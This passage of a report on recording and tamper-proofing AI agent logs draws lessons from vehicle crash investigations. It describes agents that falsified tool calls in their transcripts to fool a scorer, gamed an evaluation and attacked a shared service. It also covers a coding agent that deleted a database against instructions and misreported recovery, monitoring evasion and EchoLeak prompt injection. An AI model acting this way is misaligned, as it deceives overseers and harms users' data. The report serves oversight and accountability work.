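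Unlike the NTSB, METR could not demand evidence or decide what to publish, but it could point out in its drafts what was missing. It did so twice, and OpenAI invited it back each time. METR obtained the nearly complete set of transcripts on the last visit and discovered the falsified entries only after that.

### Transcripts that were wrong when written

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that an agent falsified. Some show one command while the computer ran another, and others show output that the agent had prepared. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating and wanted to fool it, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and warned that it might have missed subtler ones.

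OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This appears to conflict with METR's report, which found falsified outputs in the transcripts METR received and said a scorer would probably have used the same transcripts. OpenAI may have meant that no agent changed a log after it was stored, and METR found no successful case of that either. OpenAI's monitors may also read a different record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before the two were published on the same day, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

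If METR is right, these entries were false from the start, so protecting the log against later changes would not have been enough. In the Philadelphia crash, the Elantra's recorder correctly registered a latched seat belt that nobody was wearing, but no one had tried to deceive the sensor. When an agent can interfere with the software that reports its actions, investigators need a record of what it did from a source it does not control.

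### Three kinds of cause

A year before the incident, Ezell and colleagues proposed sorting the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and what they call cognitive errors. System factors are in place before anyone gives the agent a task, and include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles all this, such as overlooking a file or choosing a forbidden course of action.

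Each kind of cause needs different data. Reasoning text and recorded actions can help with all three, but documentation of the system mainly sheds light on system factors, and information about tools on contextual ones. Applied to the Hugging Face incident, the framework shows where outside scrutiny stopped:

| Kind of cause | In the Hugging Face incident | Data needed | Who has examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
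| System | Training that sometimes rewarded cheating | Training records, system documentation, change logs | OpenAI |
| Context | Impossible tasks; a shared service that let agents communicate | Instructions, information the agent received, details of the tools | OpenAI and METR |
| Agent's reasoning | Recognizing that the attack was out of bounds and continuing | Reasoning text, actions and results | OpenAI and METR |

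There is strong evidence about the conditions the agents faced. An agent given an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

The only public account of the training is OpenAI's. The company reports that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether misbehavior originated in particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address it. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

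Legal proceedings may reveal more. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the suit reaches discovery, the state could seek the training records and any messages about the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue. The Key Largo plaintiffs got their most important evidence this way, but it took years. The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, Bloomberg reported on December 4. The public may see only a summary of what the Commission collects.

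### How long to keep the logs, and what to remove

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. They suggest longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things through a user's account. Incident reports would contain either redacted logs or only the parts without private information, and investigators could ask for the rest.

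The default retention period has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem. OpenAI traced the agents' first file on the shared service to April 20 and their first message to May 12, but it did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20. If it had deleted these records after 30 days, Anthropic's default for customers' data in 2025, both would have been gone by then.

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict limits on who qualifies for these agreements could at least reduce misuse. Redaction can protect intellectual property as well as privacy. OpenAI cited intellectual property for many of its cuts to METR's report, and removing users' names from a log would not settle disputes over cuts like these.

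### Incidents in ordinary use

Most incidents leave much less of a record. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted the app's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. The chat recorded the agent's claim, but checking it required the database itself.

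The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files after asking Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, to move them into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, so each one overwrote the last. Gupta pieced this together from the commands in the session. The requested actions all looked reasonable, but the files were lost because the computer did something different from what the agent had requested.

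Outsiders have even less information about EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public notices describe what happened but do not explain why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or detected that the text was suspicious and followed it anyway. These failures need different fixes. Without logs and details of the patch, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether it chose the right one.

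### Logs from tests

Developers also run agents through many tests, and the logs can show whether the scores are valid. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated airline help desk test that 13 models had taken and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

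The increase is large mostly because the 25 removed tasks had very low scores. The two averages imply that models had scored only about 1.6% on them. The researchers began their search with tasks that almost every model failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them. Their basic point still holds, because a list of passes and failures could not have shown that a task was faulty.

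They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules. Ford's "attentive" label for the San Antonio driver had a similar weakness.

Kirgis and colleagues call for standard log formats and for controlled access to logs that are too sensitive to publish. They also argue that a model too unreliable to do a long task can still be good at checking a log for one specific behavior. METR's experience only partly supports this. Its first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and a later search for transcript tampering found many of them but missed some.

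### Reasoning text as evidence

Reasoning text helps catch misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had one model watch another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning text and 60% when it saw only the actions. Kirgis and colleagues mention a model that considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly, so its answers alone would not have shown that it had considered doing badly.

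But reasoning text can leave out factors that influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the right answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. A factor's presence in the reasoning text is therefore much stronger evidence that it influenced the model than its absence is evidence that it didn't.

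Training can lead models to leave more out of their reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker's group that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning text, and METR thinks this may be why the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read theirs. A search of all the transcripts found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning text to fool the scorer.

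Investigators can disagree about agents' motives even when the reasoning text is frank. METR had its analysis model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Nearly all showed an interest in how the scorer worked. The model labeled this the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

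A driver gives a statement after the crash, when they may have forgotten things and have reason to worry about blame. The San Antonio driver, for example, did not recall two alerts. An agent's reasoning text is closer to a cockpit voice recording, because the agent produces it before it acts. The explanation an agent gives when someone asks it afterwards what went wrong is more like a driver's statement. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", which is no evidence of why it had deleted the database.

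Crash investigators use recorded data to check what drivers tell them. In the Hugging Face transcripts, an agent's own account sometimes showed that the recorded data was false. After one agent's falsified command returned a false result, the agent wrote in its reasoning text that the trick had worked.

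## How a log can be made tamper-evident

Some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face incident were false from the moment the agents produced them. A log can also start out accurate and change later, and the right protection depends on who might change it:

- An outsider breaks into the machine that holds the log and removes traces of the break-in.
- A member of the operator's staff, such as an administrator, edits entries to hide a mistake.
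- The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, rewrites the log before handing it to a court or a customer.
- An agent with write access deletes or changes entries, on purpose or by accident.

*The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) gives a similar list for cars, where owners, drivers, attackers, insiders and remote operators may all try to alter traces.

The agent is the easiest of these to stop, because the operator can take away its write access to the log. A separate program then keeps the log, and the agent can only submit entries to it. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, also has the platform that runs the log sign each entry with a key the agent doesn't have.

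The operator is the hardest party to stop from tampering with a log, because it controls the log, the program that writes it and usually the keys. Nobody can prevent a company from changing a file on its own machine, but cryptography can let others detect the change.

### Chaining the entries

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

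A *hash chain* ties each log entry to all the entries before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The hash of entry 3 covers the text of entry 3 and the hash of entry 2, which also covers entry 1. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros, in place of a previous hash.

Suppose an agent was asked to cancel a duplicate order and canceled the wrong one. Its log has four entries. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters:

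| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks the agent to cancel the duplicate order | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent requests cancellation of order 5512 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Shop's system confirms the cancellation | a94b | 03d8 |
| 4 | Agent tells the user that the duplicate is gone | 03d8 | e6f2 |

*AuditWeave* (2026), a system for recording AI-assisted work, runs two checks on every entry. It recalculates the entry's own hash, and it compares the stored previous hash with the hash of the entry before. Now suppose someone changes "5512" in entry 2 to "5511", or removes entry 4:

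| Change to the log | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Latest hash, against an outside copy (e6f2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text in entry 2 | Own hash fails | Passes | Passes | Matches |
| New text and new own hash in entry 2 | Passes | Previous hash fails | Passes | Matches |
| New text in entry 2, all later hashes recalculated | Passes | Passes | Passes | Doesn't match |
| Entry 4 cut off, nothing else changed | Passes | Passes | Gone | Doesn't match |

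The hash formula is public, so anyone who can write to the whole file can alter an entry, recalculate the hashes from that point on, and pass every check. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because no remaining entry refers to them. The only way to detect either change is to compare the log with a copy of the latest hash stored where the attacker can't reach it. Whoever keeps that copy doesn't need to see any of the log's text.

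In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a simulated agent log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone detected the changes at nine positions and missed those to the last entry. Their edits must have left the later hashes unchanged, since the chain would otherwise have missed every edit. The 90% detection rate therefore applies only to an attacker who does not recompute those hashes.

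### Erasing old keys

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a way to stop an intruder from rewriting what a machine logged before the break-in. The machine starts with a secret key and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it takes three steps:

1. It uses the current key to calculate a tag for the entry's chain hash. Only someone with that key can produce the tag.
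2. It hashes the key to get the next key.
3. It permanently erases the old key.

Hashing works in only one direction, so an intruder who breaks in after the fourth entry finds the key for the fifth but can't work out the key for the second from it. The intruder can alter entry 2 and recalculate the chain, but can't recalculate the tags. The trusted machine can check every tag because it has the first key and can derive the rest from it. Cryptographers call this *forward security*.

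The scheme also protects the end of a finished log. When the machine closes the log, it writes a final entry and erases the last key, so an intruder who later removes entries can't write a valid new ending.

The scheme protects existing entries if an outsider, a staff member or an agent later gains control of the machine. From then on the intruder can log anything, as Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge. The scheme does little against an operator that controlled the machine from the start, because the operator could have kept a copy of every key.

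It is also most useful for devices that are often offline, such as cars. Schneier and Kelsey note that a machine with a reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is written. Most AI agents have such a connection.

No cryptographic method can prevent deletion. To prevent it, Schneier and Kelsey recommend storage that a computer can write to but not erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cloud providers offer storage that locks files against changes for a set period. Write-once storage stops an agent and most staff from erasing the log, but an operator can still destroy the disk or refuse to hand it over.

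### Proving one entry among a million

Proving that an old entry belongs to a hash chain requires a hash for every later entry. For a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, that takes about 800 megabytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) shows that arranging the hashes in a tree reduces this to about 3 kilobytes.

To build such a *Merkle tree*, a computer first hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step until a single hash, the *root*, remains. In the four-entry log, the hashes of entries 1 and 2 are joined and hashed to give A, those of entries 3 and 4 give B, and A and B give the root.

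Someone who has the root can check entry 2 with only B and the hash of entry 1, which together form an *inclusion proof*. They hash entry 2, combine the result with the hash of entry 1 to get A, and combine A with B. If the result equals the root, entry 2 is in the log unchanged.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. Twenty levels cover 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, so proving that one entry among a million is in the log takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The person checking the proof doesn't see the other entries, which may contain other customers' data.

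A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The log's keeper supplies one hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines it with the old root, and the result should equal the new root. The two won't match if anyone has changed or removed one of the first four entries.

These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach note that if a log's keeper knows nobody will audit a particular root, it can tamper with the entries under that root. The keeper can also *fork* the log, showing different versions to different people. Each version passes its own checks, so people can detect the fork only by comparing roots. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the chain nor the tree exposed a fork until the recorder published its roots.

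The best-known public use of Merkle trees is Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can check these logs for suspicious certificates. A log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. According to an earlier draft, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen such a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log doesn't provide one, that is evidence that it isn't working correctly. The upload receipt in the Key Largo Tesla similarly proved that the company had received a file it couldn't find.

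### Putting the latest hash out of reach

A *log head* is the latest root or chain hash plus the number of entries. The log's keeper signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Once an outside party has a copy of the head, the operator can't rewrite the entries it covers without producing a head that differs from that copy. If only the operator keeps the head, everyone still has to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about logs inside a company's own systems.

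There are several places to lodge a log head:

| Where the head goes | What an investigator has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A customer or auditor | That this party kept the head and isn't colluding | Both sides must arrange it in advance |
| A timestamp authority, which signs the head with the current time | The authority's clock and key | The operator could have two versions stamped and show only one |
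| A public transparency log | The log's operator and the people auditing it | Everyone has to agree on which log counts |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Fees, and dependence on the network |

A timestamp authority never sees the log. An operator that rewrites its log after an incident can't get an old timestamp for the new version, so it could deceive people only by preparing both versions in advance. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, proposes using providers that the European Union recognizes as qualified, because EU law presumes that data timestamped by these providers is intact.

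Bindschaedler and colleagues favor a blockchain when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. If the recorder publishes a head after every 100 entries, they estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But a company that buys an agent service can name an intermediary in the contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamp authority or transparency log may then be cheaper and simpler, though they did not test the alternatives.

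Wherever the operator sends the heads, the newest entries have no outside protection until the operator sends the next one. An agent that logs one entry per second would have up to 100 seconds of unprotected entries at the interval above. The operator could also delay a head on purpose, so somebody has to watch for late ones.

Protected hardware can make the recorder harder to corrupt. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that is designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's administrator. If the signing key never leaves it, staff can't copy the key and sign a rewritten log elsewhere. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has swapped the recorder for a modified version. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier system that built append-only memory into a computer's trusted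 core and reduced performance by about 4%. But Crosby and Wallach note that such designs depend on the hardware resisting someone with complete physical access to it, and the operator usually has that access.

### What an intact log can leave out

All these methods protect an entry only after it reaches the log. The hashes will still match if the entry was false when it was written, or if the recorder never wrote it.

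In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can pass verification even when the records in it were false from the start. They added a hash chain to Aider, a program that provides the scaffolding for a coding agent, and made Aider write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, Aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

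They also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another widely used scaffolding program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Because the records still looked complete, an ordinary design choice had the same effect as tampering.

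Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered versions. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered versions.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a formal argument that stronger cryptography can't reveal an action missing from the log. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent two approved emails. In another, it also sent a third, unapproved email and didn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so no test of that log can tell them apart, even if every entry has a valid signature.

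Disproving the company's statement is easier than supporting it. A single delivered email that is missing from a complete list of approvals disproves it. To support the statement, the company needs an independent record that would have captured any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail server that every message must pass through. This reasoning holds only if the independent record is accurate and neither the agent nor the team running it can alter it.

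### Numbering, heartbeats and independent records

*Sequence numbers* can reveal some omissions. If a log goes from entry 41 to entry 43, one is missing. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate numbered records for an agent's calls to its model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. The numbers can't reveal an action that bypassed all these points, or an event that the recorder dropped before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder can't be defeated within one organization, and that the most one can do is make its records conflict with someone else's.

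A *heartbeat* is an entry that the recorder writes at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. Without heartbeats, an hour in which the agent did nothing looks the same as an hour in which the recorder was off. Heartbeats show that the recorder was running, but not that it captured everything.

The recorder can also write an entry before each action. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format from a security company, would require high-risk systems to do this for any action that changes something outside the agent. The request would then be on record even if the system crashed while carrying it out. The format has a field for whether an entry came before or after the action, but the recorder could enter a false value, so an outside timestamp is better evidence.

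Independent records from the tools and services an agent uses are the most valuable of these remedies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a nonrefundable business-class ticket after the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The paper proposes that the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier, so that the user can find out where the request changed.

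Dai and colleagues tested a version of this idea. A program outside the scaffolding recorded everything that passed between the scaffolding and the model, as well as every process started and file changed. They compared this record with the agent's log. Events found only in the outside record had been omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log had been invented or rewritten. The comparison caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had missed.

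In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set of logs, it had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions they had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same cause, which suggests that the rules need adjusting to each log format before anyone relies on them. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days.

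Recording only the traffic with the model would not have been enough. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the traffic record contained the same false result. The record of processes showed the failure in all 11 such cases.

An operator that runs the outside recorder could falsify its record too, but the model's provider may hold its own copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the outside record exactly.

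### Deleting content without breaking the chain

A permanent log can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but removing an entry breaks the chain.

The usual solution is to keep the content out of the chain. The log stores a hash of each piece of content, and the operator stores the encrypted content elsewhere. To delete the content, the operator destroys the decryption key. The chain still passes its checks because the hash remains. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions agents may take, clears the expired encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. An investigator can then tell a routine deletion from an unexplained gap.

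In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software calculates each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret. Deleting only an entry's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. Likewise, anyone with the master secret can recalculate a deleted batch key. Separate random keys would avoid this problem, but the operator would have to store and protect one for every entry.

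The hash can also leak information. If the content is just a phone number, someone can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a random value to the content before hashing prevents this, provided the operator destroys that value along with the key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not always satisfy the GDPR. Whether it does depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining information can still be linked to a person. Destroying a key is also irreversible, so a preservation hold has to cover the keys as well as the files.

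### Costs, prototypes and draft standards

The measured costs of these methods are low:

| System | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach's tree | One processor core handled 1,750 entries a second, or 10,500 with signing done elsewhere | 80 million system-log entries |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Typically 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log | Mostly simulated agent activity |
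| Dai and colleagues' outside record | 1.08 times the size of the agent logs it checks; 2.78 times as they stored it | Short coding tasks |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system takes 48 microseconds per entry, about 28 more than plain logging, although they write that it "adds" 48. Every hundredth entry takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also builds and signs a log head. Even that is short compared with most calls to an AI model, so speed is a weak reason for leaving these protections out.

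However, few developers have adopted these techniques. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a second model gave the same result. Most of the systems that would provide such a record are recent research designs. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals an agent's whole session in a signed package with a trusted timestamp.

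Researchers have proposed similar protections for vehicles. *Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025) describes a crash recorder that sends event data to a network whose other participants verify it and add it to a blockchain. *AI-Powered Anomaly Detection with Blockchain for Real-Time Security and Reliability* (2025) proposes hashing and signing important sensor measurements before storing them. Either approach could reveal later changes to the data, but neither could have supplied data for the empty BlueCruise module in San Antonio.

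Standards for agent logs are still in draft. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft from an IETF working group requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. But its minimum fields include only the action requested, without details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still not show where an agent had sent a confidential file. The proposals by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed.

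Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't require the records to be cryptographically protected. In July 2026, the EU postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Sharif's draft of August 2026 still says the duty takes effect that month.

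## Logging requirements for AI agents, derived from the crash record

The crash record supports eleven logging requirements for AI agents. These are inferences, not requirements written by crash investigators, and each assumes that a gap that hampered a car investigation would hamper an agent investigation in the same way. Researchers and standards bodies have reached some of the same requirements by starting from software rather than crashes, which gives those requirements separate support.

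### What to record

The Katy crash showed that a record of the software being on doesn't establish who was in control. An agent's log has a similar problem if it records only that "the agent" did something, because instructions can come from several sources and the agent carries them out with some account's permissions. The log should therefore record the source of every piece of text the model received, the account and permissions behind each action, and the name of anyone who approved it. This shows which instructions the agent received, but not which it followed.

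*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a similar rule from OWASP, a software security organization, under which audit logs must capture "approver identity, timestamp, action parameters, and decision outcomes". Zhao points out that agents often record their own approvals. The approval entry should instead come from the system where a person clicked "approve".

Requested and executed actions need separate fields. In Philadelphia, nobody could tell whether the collision warning the car requested ever reached the driver, and Gemini CLI lost a user's files because the computer did something other than what the agent had requested. The executed-action field is useful only if the tool fills it in. If the agent's software writes "done" whenever it sends a request, the field only repeats the request. When no result comes back, the entry should read "unknown", because a default value can mislead,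 as "moving" could have in Ford's data.

*The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, guidance from AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for agents, also recommends recording both the request and what happened. In its example, an agent issues a refund in seconds, but the company may later have to explain which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

The NTSB's proposed list for cars includes refused activations, alerts and faults. Ford's separate fields for emergency braking showed that neither driver had switched it off. The equivalents for an agent are refused permissions, blocked tool calls, warnings that the user dismissed, failed connections and safeguards that somebody disabled. Without records of these events, the log of an agent that deletes a table on its first attempt looks the same as the log of one that deletes it after the database has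 rejected five attempts.

Recording should also be continuous. Ford's two-second window did not include the moment when the car ahead changed lanes, and a crash-triggered recorder would have kept no data from the Mountain View car's earlier trips. An agent may misread a file in the morning and act on the mistake in the afternoon, so its log should run from the first instruction of a task to the last action, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong.

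Some harms have no triggering event. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes an agent that screens résumés, interviews applicants and makes the final hiring decision. If the agent is biased, no single rejection looks like an incident. Continuous logs preserve the decisions, but someone has to compare them to detect the bias, so the operator should also schedule checks across many tasks.

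Uber could test its fix for the Tempe crash because it had a detailed record of what the old software did. To do the same with an agent, investigators need the model version, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the settings. They also need the recorded result of every tool call, since the live systems will have changed by the time they replay the case. Even so, a replay may not reproduce the error, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Investigators would have to run the case many times and report how often the error recurred. Developers also retire old models, so somebody has to keep the old version runnable for as long as the logs are kept.

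A record this full poses a serious risk because it will contain customers' emails, medical details and passwords, which makes it worth stealing. A recorder can replace each password with a fingerprint before writing the entry, which still shows which credential the agent used. The operator can also store the content separately and let most investigators see only the times, accounts, actions and results, though even these show who wrote to whom. Chan and colleagues also raise the concentration of power as a concern, and a few companies holding detailed records of what everyone's agents do would be a clear case of it.

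### Keeping the record

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio Ford held no data about the crash, and investigators found this out only when they needed the data. An agent's recorder should raise an alarm as soon as it stops recording. Riskier agents should also stop when their recorders do, much as Uber's test cars could hand back control after a recording fault. But anyone who can crash the recorder can then also stop the agent, so an agent that does urgent work needs a person ready to take over.

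The log should also be stored where the agent can't change it. The evidence for this comes from the Hugging Face incident, in which agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. Crash investigations offer almost no support, because the cars did not tamper with their own recorders. Zhao notes that an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log. The recorder should therefore sit between the agent and its tools, under an account the agent can't use.

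Every entry in an agent's log needs a timestamp from a synchronized clock and an identifier that ties it to the task. Investigators could line up the two Fords' timelines only because one module recorded both kinds of time, and METR had to estimate when OpenAI's agents acted.

This is hardest to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that existing audit rules assume one application and one transaction, whereas work shared by agents has to be pieced together "across agents, clocks, and organizations". *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that no single log contains the whole decision in such cases. US lenders, for example, must be able to give a credit applicant the principal reasons for a decision, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that meeting that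 standard required recording the messages between agents as well as the calls to the model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would make the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the agents' records coherent. That works where one company runs the layer, but there may be no such company when a traveler's agent books through an airline's agent. The two sides would then have to agree by contract to pass an identifier with each request and keep their own logs. A business can't force a party it has no contract with to keep records, but it can refuse requests without an identifier.

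Agents can also create other agents, and Chan and colleagues wrote that no method existed for determining when this had happened. Giving each new agent its own credentials would help, but an agent that used its parent's credentials would still look like the parent.

In the Key Largo case, a log of deletions could have shown what happened to the snapshot on Tesla's servers. Every routine deletion should leave a log entry, and an operator should be able to suspend deletion of everything linked to a task as soon as anyone reports a problem. This suspension must also cover data held by the model's developer and the tool providers, because each deletes data on its own schedule.

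Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer promises to store nothing. The customer can still keep the log on its own machines, and the developer could keep only hashes, which would later show whether the customer had altered its copy. This arrangement fails if the customer is the suspect and destroys the log. For agents that could do serious harm to outsiders, a developer probably shouldn't offer zero retention unless a third party holds the record.

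### Reading the record and hearing of an incident

Cruise's incident database did not record which files employees opened, so it could not help settle who had known about the dragging. An agent's operator should log every time someone opens, copies or exports part of the evidence. Only one crash supports this requirement, but logging access takes little effort and also protects privacy, since employees are less likely to browse customers' data if their access is recorded.

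Only Tesla could read the Williston car's memory card, and only Ford could decode the BlueCruise data. An agent's log should be in a documented format that outsiders can read without the vendor's help, and the documentation should explain what blank and default values mean. AAIF also gives a commercial reason for a shared format, which is that it lets a company keep its evidence when it changes vendors.

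Finally, someone has to find out that an incident happened. Ford, for instance, learned of the San Antonio crash only from an online forum. An agent's operator could set automatic notices for mass deletions, unusually large payments, the use of credentials that the task didn't include and the disabling of safeguards. These signals are much less reliable than an airbag deployment, because a mass deletion is often what the user wanted. The notice should therefore go first to a named person at the operator and to the customer, who can judge whether to report it further.

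A company's lawyers may object to these requirements because the logs can be used against it in court, although Tesla's own lawyer also relied on the recovered data in the Key Largo trial. When recording is voluntary, careful companies produce evidence against themselves that careless ones avoid. A compulsory minimum removes the careless companies' advantage, which is the stronger answer to the objection.

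Lawmakers could also protect reports without protecting logs, as US law does for NTSB reports. The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

### The requirements as tests

An auditor could check each requirement with a test. "Strong" support means more than one crash and at least one agent incident showed the need for a requirement. "Moderate" means more than one crash, or one crash and one agent incident. "Weak" means a single case. These grades measure how often the problem has come up, not whether the requirement would solve it. The time limits are starting values and are not based on experiments.

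| Requirement | Test | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Control and permissions | For any action, the log shows the account, its permissions at that moment, the sources of the model's input and anyone who approved | Strong: Katy, Austin, EchoLeak |
| Requested and executed actions | Each tool call has a request and a separate result supplied by the tool, or "unknown" | Strong: Tempe, Philadelphia, Gemini CLI |
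| Denials, alerts, faults, disabled safeguards | Testers trigger one of each, and each produces an entry with a time and an account | Moderate: San Antonio, Philadelphia |
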